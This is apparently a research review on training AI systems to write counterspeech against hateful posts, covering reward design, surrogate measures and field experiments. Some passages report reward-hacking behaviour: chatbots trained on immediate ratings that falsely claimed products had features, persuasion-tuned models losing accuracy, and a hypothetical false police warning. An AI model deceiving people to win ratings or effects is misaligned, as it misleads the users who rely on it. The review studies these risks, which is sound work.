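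These findings are correlations, because nobody assigned the replies at random, so they don't justify advice such as "show respect" or "avoid saying 'you'". For example, 100 mild hateful posts might get 80 respectful replies and 20 aggressive ones, while 100 vicious posts get the reverse. If 10% of the mild senders and 40% of the vicious ones return with more hate whatever anyone tells them, hateful returns will follow 16% of the respectful replies and 34% of the aggressive ones, even though the replies had no effect. A classifier trained on such data would learn to score respectful replies higher, and its predictions would be accurate as long as people kept choosing their replies in the same way. If a model sent respectful replies to everyone, the apparent benefit would disappear.

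Song and colleagues report much better predictions than the earlier studies. Their best model, a version of the BERT language model trained on several related tasks at once, scored an F1 of 0.77 on the three outcomes. Llama 3.1 8B, with no training for the task, scored 0.33, close to 0.31, the score for always guessing the most common outcome.

The high score may be inflated. The best model's overall recall matches a simple average across the three outcomes, as it would if they were equally common in the test data, but nearly half the corpus consists of non-hateful returns. If the researchers balanced the outcomes by copying the rarer cases before they set the test data aside, some test cases would also have been in the training data. A two-stage predictor built from the same type of model, whose results do fit the natural proportions, scored 0.53, close to the best scores in the two studies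 of incivility, 0.52 and 0.51. The post again accounted for most of the score. The best type of model scored 0.73 from the hateful comment alone, and including the reply added only four points.

### Training on real reactions

Two projects outside counterspeech show what the method can do with better data. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a model to write advertisements. Advertisers on Facebook often try several texts with the same picture, title and audience. For each pair of texts, the researchers marked the one that a larger share of viewers had clicked on as "preferred", then trained a reward model on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula, as a developer would with annotators' choices. Thousands of people could see each text, and none of them had to give an opinion.

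Jiang and colleagues then tested the model's effect on real behaviour. They randomly gave 34,849 advertisers either this model or one trained to imitate well-written advertisements. Over ten weeks, advertisers with the new model had a 6.7% higher click rate (p = 0.03). This is good evidence that training on reactions can work better than imitating good writing. The trial did not include a model trained on people's ratings, so it doesn't show whether reactions are a better reward than ratings. It also measured clicks as a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal.

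Persuasion is closer to counterspeech. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had UK adults discuss political issues with language models and state their opinions before and after. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's belief would move. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked one. This is generate-and-select again, but here the researchers measured the effect by comparing participants with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Selection increased the shift in opinion by 2.3 percentage points for two open models. Fine-tuning on the 9,000 most persuasive dialogues added 0.3 points, which could be due to chance.

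The two methods rank in the same order as they did under Hong and Blanco's classifier, but here the effects were measured on real people. This lends some support to the idea that a model needs to compare successes with failures and gains little from copying successes. But the gain from selection averaged only 0.6 points on models that their developers had already trained extensively. The participants were also paid volunteers reporting opinions, not angry strangers deciding what to post. The techniques that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, an early sign of the risk of manipulation.

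Some work that looks similar trains on approval instead. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) uses the heart emoji that chatbot users attach to answers they like, which is still a measure of judged quality, with the recipient as the judge. The paper also mentions another possible signal, whether a user comes back the next day. This would measure behaviour, but not necessarily benefit to the user.

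### Training on simulated reactions

Counterspeech has no equivalent of Facebook's archive, because a sender who has read one reply cannot react to another as if it were the first. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*, describe the same difficulty in recommending products and videos, where showing a user one item changes what the user will think of the next. They trained a simulator on records from a Chinese short-video platform to predict how a person with a given history would react to an item. They then had a second model propose several items for the same history and used the simulator's predicted ratings as that model's reward.

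Li and colleagues tested the trained model on a different task, picking from a list the item that a real user had preferred. With 1.7 billion parameters, it matched or beat much larger models. The correct answers were real users' choices, so the simulator, unlike Hong and Blanco's classifier, did not grade the model it had trained.

A simulator can also generate a reply's consequences for a judge to consider before rating it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training a chatbot that advises a simulated shopper. In the ordinary method, an evaluator rates the advice at the end of the conversation. In the paper's method, the evaluator first sees what the shopper bought and whether it met the shopper's needs. Models trained on the immediate ratings learned to say that televisions had features they lacked, while models trained on the later ratings were more likely to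 say that no option fitted. A comparable judge of counterspeech would see the sender's next comment before scoring the reply.

The result then depends on how realistic the simulated person is. *RLVER* (2025) rewards a supportive chatbot when a simulated user's mood improves, and compares two simulated users. One warms to general encouragement even when the chatbot does not address the user's goal. The other reveals less and responds well only if the chatbot addresses the goal directly. *EIBench* (2026) adds a reward for each turn, so a reply that upsets the simulated user counts against the model even if the conversation ends well. For counterspeech, a simulated sender who is too easily won over would train a model to write kind platitudes.

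Researchers in counterspeech have been slower to train on reactions. *Speaking at the Right Level* (2025), which generates answers to health misinformation, rewards a combination of user preference and readability. *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech* (2026) treats persuasiveness and empathy as perceived qualities of the text and states that they do not measure its effect. A developer could build a simulated sender from ReEco, but it would learn from replies that people chose for particular posts, and would make the same error as the classifier that rewards respect for no reason. Avoiding that error would require training data that includes randomly assigned replies.

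## The case for keeping both scores, in different roles

Randomly assigning replies would make measured effects more reliable, but it would not stop a model from learning to lie if lies got posts deleted. The main reason to keep both scores is that raters can catch those lies, while measured effects can show that a courteous reply made its recipient angrier. Proposals for keeping both differ in the role they give each score.

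### A minimum standard for every reply

The most direct proposal uses ratings to rule replies out and effects to choose among the rest. For a given post, the developer looks for the reply y that maximises

E(y), subject to Q₁(y) ≥ q₁, Q₂(y) ≥ q₂ and Q₃(y) ≥ q₃

Here E is the expected effect, such as the rise in the chance that the sender deletes the post. The Qs are ratings for truthfulness, civility and openness about who is writing, and each q is the lowest acceptable rating. A weighted sum is the more familiar way to combine goals in training. It maximises

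E(y) + λ × Q(y)

where λ sets how much a point of quality is worth. CoARL's reward was a sum of this sort, though all of its parts described the text.

The two methods can choose different replies. Suppose three replies to one post have the following invented scores, with a single quality rating for simplicity.

| Reply | Extra deletions (percentage points) | Judged quality (1 to 5) | Sum with λ = 1 | Sum with λ = 3 |
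|---|---|---|---|---|
| False warning that the police have logged the post | 8 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 14.0 |
| True reminder that the sender's family can see it | 4 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 14.5 |
| Detailed appeal to empathy | 1 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 15.1 |

A minimum quality of 3 excludes the false warning, and the reminder then scores highest on effect. With a weighted sum, the false warning comes first when λ is 1 and the appeal comes first when λ is 3. The reminder never comes first, because it beats the false warning only if λ is above 2.67 and beats the appeal only if λ is below 2.5. A weighted sum can therefore miss a compromise that is decent on both scores but not the best on either.

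The weight also sets how many deletions would make up for a loss of honesty, and some people would refuse to name a number. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people may hold values they cannot measure against each other. They consider learned rewards unsuitable outside narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value for another. Someone who thinks a counterspeaker must not lie probably wouldn't accept a lie for any number of deletions, and a constraint represents that view better than a weight does.

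A minimum quality score also rules out any reply below it, however effective, and ignores quality differences above it, so a reply scoring 3.0 beats one scoring 4.9 if it is slightly more effective. A sensible fix is to treat replies as tied when the data don't show a clear difference between their effects, and then choose the one with the higher quality score. Field experiments can rarely distinguish the effects of two similar replies, so quality would decide many choices.

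Each standard needs its own minimum, because a reply can reach a minimum average score while failing badly on one standard. Under CSEval's formula, a reply with the worst possible score for aggressiveness and full marks for everything else still gets 4.0 out of 5. None of the formula's four dimensions is truthfulness, so truthfulness needs a separate minimum too.

The minimum also has to apply to each reply. Developers often build a constraint into reinforcement learning by adjusting a penalty until the model meets the standard on average. In the example above, a model could send the false warning 63% of the time and the appeal 37%. Its average quality would be 3.0 and its average effect 5.4 points, more than the honest reminder's 4. A developer who wants no lies has to check every reply before it is sent.

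The harder problem is deciding who sets the minimum. Raising it from 3 to 4 in the example changes the winner from the reminder to the appeal and cuts the effect from 4 points to 1, even though the evidence is the same. Some people would consider the reminder about family a fair warning, and others would call it intimidation. A platform might require replies so gentle that a group speaking for the targets finds them feeble, and people inside and outside targeted groups have already rated the same replies differently. How well the minimum works also depends on who applies it. Automated judges that do no better than chance on suitableness would approve replies that the experts would reject.

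### Ratings as a forecast of effects

Ratings could instead serve as a surrogate, a quick and cheap measure used in place of an outcome that is slow or costly to observe. Cancer researchers use tumour size this way when waiting for survival data would take years. A developer would then value a high rating only as a sign that the reply is likely to work.

The statistician Ross Prentice set out in 1989 what a surrogate must do. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of surrogate methods in medicine, quotes his definition: testing whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, write his main condition as

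Y ⊥ W | S, X

For counterspeech, W is which reply the sender received, S is the reply's rating, Y is the sender's later behaviour and X is what the researcher knew about the sender beforehand. The formula means that once we know S and X, also knowing W doesn't help us predict Y. If a long reply and a short one both score 4 but have different effects on similar senders, the condition fails. This is a demanding condition for a rating to meet. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for medical researchers, calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

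Athey and colleagues make the condition more plausible by combining several surrogates into an index. The researcher uses existing records to predict the outcome from the surrogates, then measures only the surrogates in a new experiment. The estimated effect is the difference in average predicted outcome between the experiment's groups. Suppose that, in past data, each extra point of rating is associated with 0.2 fewer hateful posts over the next month, and deletion of the original post within a day with 1.5 fewer. If a new model raises the average rating by half a point and the deletion rate by four percentage points, the estimated effect is (0.5 × 0.2) + (0.04 × 1.5) = 0.16 fewer hateful posts per sender.

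Besides Prentice's condition, this requires random assignment in the new experiment. It also requires what Athey and colleagues call comparability, which means that the surrogates must predict the outcome in the same way in the old records and the new experiment.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s. In Riverside, researchers had randomly assigned 4,405 welfare recipients to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, and over nine years the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set those nine-year results aside, built an index from the records of 13,725 people at three other sites, and applied it to the first six quarters of data from Riverside. The index predicted a gain of 6.1 points. The average effect over those six quarters was 11.7 points, so assuming that the early gains would last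 would have greatly overestimated the nine-year effect. With only one quarter of data, the index predicted 1.1 points, which was just as far off.

These surrogates were mostly early measurements of the outcome itself, such as current employment used to predict later employment. The equivalent in counterspeech would be the sender's posts in the first week after the reply. An annotator's rating is less direct, because the sender never sees it and can't be influenced by it. It predicts the reply's effect only if annotators notice the features that senders respond to, and whether they can needs to be tested separately.

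### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can do harm even when it improves a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. For example, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are associated with a higher risk of sudden death, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress them. A randomised trial gave one of these drugs or a placebo to 1,498 survivors whose irregular heartbeats the drugs could suppress. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on one of the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

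The same thing could happen with replies. Suppose a developer replaces a model with one whose replies get better ratings, and each model answers a large random group of senders. The invented figures below show how many senders post hate again within two weeks.

| | Share of replies rated good | Repeat hate after a good reply | Repeat hate after a poor reply | Repeat hate overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
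| Old model | 40% | 20% | 30% | 26% |
| New model | 80% | 28% | 38% | 30% |

The new model doubles the share of good replies to 80%, and with both models, senders who get good replies are less likely to post hate again than those who get poor ones. Yet the overall rate of repeat hate rises from 26% to 30%. From the old model's data, the developer would have forecast a fall to (0.8 × 20%) + (0.2 × 30%) = 22%. Something about the new model's replies makes every sender eight points more likely to post hate again, and the ratings don't measure it. For instance, senders might recognise a machine's style and resent it.

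The paradox can arise in other ways. Good replies may go to milder senders, who would have behaved better anyway. Or the new model may improve its replies to people who never change their behaviour while worsening its replies to the few who might.

*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists several recent attempts to find conditions that rule out the paradox, some of them testable. But testing those conditions requires data that link the surrogate to the outcome, which counterspeech researchers still lack.

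Experience from online platforms suggests that reversals are uncommon. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, most from industry, who compared early and late results of experiments. They largely agreed that early and late effects usually have the same sign. In 200 Netflix tests, for example, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time.

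The exceptions are a problem for counterspeech because many of them involve changes to content quality. When YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but up after three months. Facebook removed some quality filters for a random group of users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years. In both cases, a judgement about quality predicted the long-run result better than several weeks of behaviour did. Bär and colleagues followed senders for two weeks and Hangartner and colleagues for four, so a reply with good ratings and a poor early result may deserve a longer trial before a developer discards it. However, the platforms were measuring activity, and a long-run increase in a hateful user's activity would not be a success for counterspeech.

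A surrogate that works for one model may also fail for the next. Athey and colleagues give the example of clicks as a surrogate for purchases. If past advertisements were informative, clicks and purchases rose together, but a clickbait advertisement gets clicks without purchases. Training a model to raise its ratings is likely to weaken the link between ratings and outcomes in the same way, because training reinforces whatever raises the score.

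Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose checking for this each time. They use a small sample with both scores to convert a cheap AI judge's scores into predictions of a more expensive score. For each new system, they collect another small sample and test whether the average prediction error is zero. On 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, the predictions passed this test for a near-copy of the original system, a premium model and a version with a different prompt. They failed it for a system built to be unhelpful, whose actual scores averaged 0.31 below the predictions. However, the expensive score came from GPT-5, so the experiment tested whether one AI judge's scores could predict another's.

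For counterspeech, the check would need real senders. In the example above, following 200 senders who had received the new model's replies would give the developer about a three in four chance of detecting the wrong forecast, assuming these senders resembled the earlier ones. If the forecast were off by three points instead of eight, the developer would need about 1,500 senders for an 80% chance of detecting the error. That is still less work than measuring every reply's effect in the field, but the developer would have to repeat the check whenever the model changed substantially.

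### Judging after the consequences

Raters can also take effects into account themselves if they learn what followed a reply before they score it. A rater who knows that a kind reply was followed by three more slurs could mark it down, and could still mark down a lie even if it got the post deleted. This is the idea behind RLHS, the training method that Liang and colleagues tested on simulated shoppers.

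In the main experiment, the chatbot could see the prices and eight features of three products, and the shopper needed one particular feature. The shopper's true benefit was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without that feature. For a product with the feature, it was the lowest price among such products divided by the price paid, so paying $1,250 when one was available for $1,000 gives 0.8. Llama 3.1 70B played both the shopper and the evaluator, and Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 comparisons for each task.

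With immediate ratings, a chatbot based on Llama 2 7B reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the shoppers' average benefit fell to −0.71. With ratings given after the outcome, satisfaction was 0.41 and the benefit rose to 0.18.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people take the shopper's place, using chatbots based on the newer Llama 3 8B. Each person rated the service before and after learning whether the product met the requirement.

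| Chatbot trained on | First rating (1 to 5) | Rating after the outcome | True benefit | Buyers who regretted the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People's first ratings of the chatbots barely differed, although one chatbot left people far worse off. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between people's first ratings and their true benefit. This is unusually direct evidence that approval and effect can diverge, because both come from the same conversations. However, the purchases were imaginary, and the people had asked for advice, unlike someone who has written a hateful post.

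Liang and colleagues argue that moderate errors in the simulated outcome do little damage, because the chatbot can't influence them. It can raise an evaluator's hopes that a television has a certain feature, but it can't change whether the television has it. Replacing the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the chatbot's own small model still left a benefit of 0.12, down from 0.18.

That defence is much weaker for counterspeech. A product's features don't depend on what the chatbot says about them, but the consequence of a counterspeech reply is the sender's reaction to its words. The simulator has to use the reply's text to predict that reaction, so a model in training could learn phrases that soothe the simulated sender but not real people.

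There is little direct evidence of accuracy, even for shopping. Liang and colleagues compared their simulated evaluator with the majority view of 30 people in each of ten scenarios, and it picked the same store all ten times. A simulator that was right three times in four would also match all ten about 6% of the time. The evaluator's purchases and other actions matched people's 95% of the time, but the choice of a dishwasher is presumably easier to predict than an angry stranger's next post.

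Raters can also see too little of the outcome. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks and the chatbot mentioned only a $950 model, although a $770 model also had them. The evaluator learned that the purchase met the requirement but not that a cheaper one would have too. Likewise, a judge who saw only the sender's next comment in the thread could approve of a reply that led the sender to post abuse elsewhere.

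### Standards that come with a role

Raters who know the consequences still need a standard for weighing them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that "which reply do you prefer?" is the right question to ask them. They argue that developers should train AI systems to meet standards suited to their social role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on, rather than to satisfy preferences. They also object that current methods treat a judgement about one particular norm as if it were a person's preference all things considered. When someone posts something racist, an annotator may prefer a sarcastic reply and still think a moderator shouldn't write it.

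Counterspeech can serve several roles, each with different standards. We expect a mediator to be fair to both sides and to keep the conversation going. An advocate for the targets may take sides openly. A platform's moderator should state the rules accurately and apply them evenly. "Refugees are welcome here" is a good reply from an advocate but would be odd from a moderator. The role also determines which effects matter, so a developer would have to choose the role before choosing an outcome to measure.

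This is a philosophical proposal, and no experiment appears to have tested whether role-based standards lead to replies that reduce hate. Agreement among everyone affected would also be hard to get. Senders are affected too, and few people would let them veto how others answer them. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) addresses the effort of reaching agreement, but not who takes part. It proposes that AI systems use less demanding approximations of what the affected parties would agree to, depending on the time and computing power available. For example, a developer might settle routine replies by a general rule and consult members of the targeted group about difficult ones.

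OpenAI's Model Spec is a published standard, distinct from both ratings and behavioural outcomes. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it the company's formal framework for how its models behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and the others are harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

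Suppose a volunteer asks an OpenAI model to answer a hateful post. Faithfulness concerns what the volunteer wants, since the sender has asked for nothing. Honesty counts against the false police warning, however many deletions it would bring. Harm minimisation makes it relevant whether the reply will provoke more abuse, but that has to be learned from data on effects, not from the document. Training a model on such a standard still requires judgement, because someone has to decide whether each reply complies. But "Does this reply mislead?" is a narrower question than "Which do you prefer?", and people who disagree about the answer can point to the text.

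The Model Spec falls short of what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ask for in one important respect, because a company writes it and can revise it. People attacked in a hateful post have an obvious claim to a say in how a machine answers on their behalf, but they do not write the Spec and are often not the user whose instructions the model is following.

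## Which human-written replies have reduced hateful posting

At least five field studies have tried to measure how replies written by people affect those who receive them. In each, researchers searched Twitter or Reddit for hateful or abusive posts, replied to some of them from accounts they controlled, and recorded what the people who had posted them did over the following weeks. Four of the studies, all on Twitter, assigned the replies at random. None of the five reports ratings of its replies, but they show how large the effects are and how much those effects can depend on things an annotator normally doesn't see.

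### The same words from different accounts

*Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted* (Munger, 2016) tested one reply, sent from four kinds of Twitter account in August and September 2015. The reply reminded the recipient that "there are real people who are hurt when you harass them". The subjects were 242 users, all white men as far as Munger could tell, who had aimed an anti-black slur at another user and whose tweets were regularly offensive. Munger checked each profile by hand and excluded minors and people who seemed to be joking with friends. Munger sent the reply within 24 hours to 191 of the users, chosen at random, and sent nothing to the other 51, the control group.

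The accounts had cartoon portraits with the same features and smart clothes. Some paired light skin with a typically white name, and others paired dark skin with a typically black name. Munger bought followers for some accounts in each group to give them 500 to 550, while the rest had at most ten.

Only the white accounts with many followers had a clear effect. Over the next week, the 50 men who heard from them reduced their use of the slur by 0.26 times a day more than the control group did. The difference was 0.16 a day over two weeks and 0.11 over a month, and by two months it was indistinguishable from zero. Munger estimates that these 50 men used the slur 186 fewer times in the month. The estimated reductions for the other three kinds of account were smaller and could easily be due to chance.

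The message seems to have increased use of the slur in one subgroup. Among the 84 men who showed their real name or face, those who heard from a black account with few followers used the slur 0.28 times a day more than the control group in the first week. With about 17 men in each group, this may be due to chance. The results did not support Munger's predictions, made beforehand, that men who showed their identity would respond best and that the sender's white identity or large following would each help on its own.

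The experiment doesn't quite prove that the account made the difference. Munger compared each group with the control group, and finding one clear effect and three unclear ones doesn't show that the four effects differ from one another. With about 50 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed moderate effects. Accounts that disappeared are a smaller concern. Munger counted them as using no slurs, which could make a reply look more effective than it was if many of its recipients disappeared, but assuming that they had kept using slurs at their old rate gave similar, slightly smaller estimates.

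If Munger's result is right, a reply's effect also depends on the account s that sends it, and should be written E(x, y, s). The four treatments share the same text y, so a reward model gives them all the same score r(x, y). A judge that sees only the text could at best learn the average effect over accounts. If the message cut slurs by 0.26 a day when sent from one kind of account and by, say, 0.05 when sent from each of the others, the average would be about 0.10, which is wrong for all four.

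Hong and Blanco's outcome classifiers also read only the comment and the reply, so they can't take the sender's profile into account. A developer could show a judge the profile, but the judge would have to predict how these particular recipients respond to it, and Munger's own predictions suggest that this is hard. Copying the successful treatment would also mean inventing a person and buying followers, which would fail any minimum standard of openness about who is writing.

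### Appeals to a shared religion

Another experiment, reported in *#No2Sectarianism* (Siegel and Badaan, 2020), varied the identity that replies appealed to and whether elite figures endorsed the message. In February 2018, the researchers studied 957 Twitter users who had posted slurs against Shia Muslims, about two-thirds of them in the Gulf states. They replied from an account named Mohammed Ahmed, whose owner appeared to be from the Gulf, using five different messages. One made no appeal to identity, two appealed to a shared Arab identity, and two appealed to a shared religious identity. One message in each pair included an endorsement from elite figures.

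Only the religious appeal with an endorsement worked. Over the longest period analysed, which ran to day 30, its recipients' anti-Shia tweets fell by 6.4 more than the control group's. Recipients of the same appeal without the endorsement posted 1.4 more such tweets than the control group, and recipients of the endorsed Arab appeal posted 0.5 fewer, but both differences are well within the range of chance. The difference between the two religious appeals is convincing because it is about four times its standard error (the typical size of a chance error). Siegel and Badaan suggest that religious leaders may alert people to what counts as acceptable behaviour.

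The size of the effect is less certain. Users had sent an average of 10.6 anti-Shia tweets in the 30 days before the reply, but half had sent three or fewer, so the average depends heavily on a few prolific people. The successful group also seems to have started above average, because its count fell by about 0.93 on the first day and the average user had sent only 0.78 such tweets the day before. Some of that fall would probably have happened without a reply. But a model that adjusts for earlier tweets still implies a count about 75% below the control group's by the last period, so the high starting point can't be the whole explanation. The result also held when the researchers dropped each day's recruits in turn.

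Siegel and Badaan found no significant effect among users in Yemen, Syria and Iraq, and wonder whether criticism on Twitter matters less to people surrounded by sectarian violence. They also mention the small number of users there, which looks like the better explanation because the estimate for these countries in the last period was 6.2 fewer tweets, close to the 6.7 for the Gulf.

Sarkar and Coppock (2026) pooled eight estimates of the effect of religious endorsement, in work that isn't specific to counterspeech, and got an average of 0.010 with a standard error of 0.013, which is indistinguishable from zero. The individual estimates differed by more than chance would explain, so an endorsement may work in some settings and not in others. An annotator can read an endorsement in the message, unlike the colour of an avatar, but a rater from outside the region would have little basis for guessing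 that only one of the five messages would work.

### Empathy, humour and warnings

Hangartner and colleagues reversed Munger's design by keeping the accounts alike and varying the message. They used six accounts, each with about 100 followers and no sign of its owner's gender, ethnicity or nationality. The analysis covers 259 users assigned to empathy messages, 269 to warnings, 284 to humour and 538 to no reply.

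The results come in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely an outcome varies between users. To convert them into posts or percentages, multiply by the outcome's own SD:

effect in ordinary units = effect in SD × SD of the outcome

For deletion, the standard deviation (SD) was about 40 percentage points, so an effect of 0.21 SD is 8.4 points. The main results for empathy, compared with no reply, were as follows.

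| Outcome | Effect in SD | Effect in ordinary units | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender deleted the hateful tweet | +0.21 | 8.4 percentage points more | 0.009 | 0.053 |
| Xenophobic tweets over four weeks | −0.10 | 1.3 fewer | 0.056 | 0.112 |
| All tweets over four weeks | −0.13 | 91.6 fewer | 0.039 | 0.112 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the reply had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Hangartner and colleagues measured six outcomes, which made it more likely that at least one p-value would be low by chance. The Benjamini-Hochberg adjustment corrects for this by multiplying the lowest of the six p-values by six, the next by three and the third by two, then lowering any result that exceeds the one after it. None of these three adjusted values is below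 0.05. A joint test of four outcomes suggests that empathy had some effect (p = 0.017), but the same test found no significant effect for humour (p = 0.285) or warnings (p = 0.633).

The effect on later hate looks larger as a percentage. *Empathy Helps Counter Hate Speech*, the Immigration Policy Lab's summary of the experiment, reports about one-third fewer racist or xenophobic posts. That implies an average of about four posts in the control group, where the standard deviation was about 13. A standard deviation three times the average means that most people post little or nothing and a few post a great deal, so a handful of users can change the result. The measure the researchers registered in advance was the share of a user's tweets that were xenophobic, which did not change significantly. They had not planned to analyse the number of xenophobic tweets separately.

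The failure of humour and warnings matters in practice because campaign groups use both widely, but it doesn't show that every joke or warning fails. The humorous replies were all captioned animal pictures, a narrow sample of humour. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions*, an analysis of more than 130,000 discussions on German Twitter, found that sarcasm can improve a discussion, especially when organised extremist groups are present, though the sarcasm was not randomly assigned. The warning in this experiment mentioned friends and family, who may never see an anonymous account. In the later experiment by Bär and colleagues, generic warnings did better than empathy.

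### Three ways of presenting the target's perspective

The same research group ran a larger experiment the following winter to find out which kind of empathy message works best. Gennaro and colleagues analysed 2,102 users, probably based in the United States, who had posted xenophobic tweets. Besides perspective-taking and the analogical version, they used perspective-getting, in which the account said that a friend or colleague from the targeted group had received similar tweets and found them hurtful. In the fourth message, the account only expressed disapproval, saying that senders shouldn't use such language even if they were angry.

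In the table below, the deletion rates for the three individual perspective messages were converted from standard deviations (SDs). The other two columns give differences from the control group in SDs.

| Message | Senders who deleted the tweet | Later share of xenophobic tweets | Likes on the hateful tweet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 5.1% | – | – |
| Disapproval | 6.6% | −0.105 | −0.059 |
| All perspective messages | 8.7% | −0.084 | −0.133 |
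| Perspective-taking | about 8.3% | −0.053 | −0.114 |
| Analogical perspective-taking | about 9.5% | −0.113 | −0.150 |
| Perspective-getting | about 8.3% | −0.084 | −0.132 |

Together, the perspective messages had a small but statistically significant effect on deletion (adjusted p = 0.012). A campaign would have to send about 28 such messages to get one extra deletion, and more than nine in ten recipients would leave their tweets up. The analogical message did best, but the differences among the three messages, and between each of them and disapproval, could easily be due to chance.

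The evidence on later hateful posting is weaker. Over the next four weeks, xenophobic tweets made up 0.6% of the control group's tweets and 0.3% in the groups that got replies, but none of the differences is statistically significant. In a conference abstract, Gennaro and colleagues wrote that the perspective messages had reduced the share of new xenophobic tweets, which is a firmer claim than the data support. The published paper describes the estimate as limited and not significant.

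The experiment also gives a partial check on the 2021 result, because the earlier empathy messages were a form of perspective-getting. The effect on deletion was 0.21 SD (8.4 percentage points) in the first experiment and 0.12 SD (3.2 percentage points) in the second. Averaging the two, with more weight on the more precise estimate, gives about 0.16 SD, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.06 to 0.25. This average may still overstate the effect, because empathy was the best of three strategies in the first experiment, and the best of several noisy results tends to be partly luck.

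Munger's message was also an appeal to empathy, but it had no clear effect when it came from a white account with few followers. The accounts in the later experiments had no visible race and either 100 or about 900 followers, yet their messages increased deletions. A large following and a shared race may strengthen an appeal to empathy, but it doesn't seem to need both to work.

### Bystanders' likes and senders' answers

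Gennaro and colleagues found that xenophobic tweets averaged 1.98 likes in the control group, 1.50 after disapproval and 0.91 after a perspective message. Deleted tweets counted as having no likes, so extra deletions account for some of the fall. But raising deletions from 5.1% to 8.7% would lower the average only to about 1.90, unless the deleted tweets were unusually popular. Bystanders may therefore have liked the tweets less often after seeing somebody object. The adjusted p-value for the fall in likes is 0.080 for the perspective messages together and 0.040 for the analogical message alone. Retweets also fell, from 0.28 to 0.14 after perspective messages and to 0.10 after disapproval, but neither change is significant.

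Buerger describes a more controlled test of bystanders, in which Álvarez-Benjumea and Winter had 180 people read an online discussion and add a comment. People who saw hateful comments followed by objections were about as hostile as those who saw the hateful comments alone. Removing the most extreme comments did reduce hostility. The thread never changed, so participants could not hold a conversation. They were also writing comments, whereas the Twitter users were deciding whether to click "like".

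Senders' visible answers are an unreliable measure of what a reply achieved. Gennaro and colleagues read the 418 answers that senders wrote to their messages. Only 13 were apologetic, and 180 repeated the xenophobic claim or attacked the account. A formula that scores the rest of the conversation, like the one Hong and Blanco used for training, would have treated many of these messages as failures, and a rater shown the next comment might have too. Yet the messages led more senders to delete their tweets than silence did. The senders who answered angrily may not be the ones who deleted their tweets, and a person who deletes a tweet without answering leaves nothing in the thread to read.

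### Disapproval and reminders of norms on Reddit

Disapproval worked better on Reddit, though in a weaker kind of study. In *Artificial intelligence against hate*, Bilewicz, Tempska and colleagues (2021) used a bot that looked like an ordinary male user. For about six months it monitored r/MensRights and r/TooAfraidToAsk and answered personal attacks after a delay of three to six minutes. It assembled its replies from phrases people had written in advance. Personal attacks are a broader category than hate speech, since they need not concern anyone's race, religion or sex.

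The outcome was the share of a user's comments that were personal attacks in the 60 days before and after the reply.

| Reply | Users | Attacks before | Attacks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disapproval of the language | 208 | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| Reminder of the value of respect | 141 | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| Empathy with the person attacked | 105 | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| No reply | 437 | 1.9% | 2.0% |

For someone who writes 100 comments in two months, attacks fall from 2.3 to 1.7 after disapproval. All three declines differ significantly from the change among users who got no reply, but not from one another.

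The main weakness is the comparison group. These users came from other communities, because the bot replied publicly and anyone in its two communities might have seen it. Bilewicz and colleagues therefore call the study a quasi-experiment. Another weakness is that the bot reached people just after an attack, when some were probably behaving unusually badly and would have improved anyway, while the comparison group's "before" and "after" were divided at a random moment. The researchers also kept only users who commented at least as much afterwards as before, so the results leave out anyone whom a reply drove away.

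Other evidence from Reddit is less encouraging. USC Viterbi's *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Countering Hate Speech on Reddit* (2024) describes a study of newcomers to hate communities that Reddit has since banned. It found that arguing with newcomers was ineffective at getting them to post less offensively or leave. Neither study assigned replies at random, so neither settles whether counterspeech reduces hateful posting.

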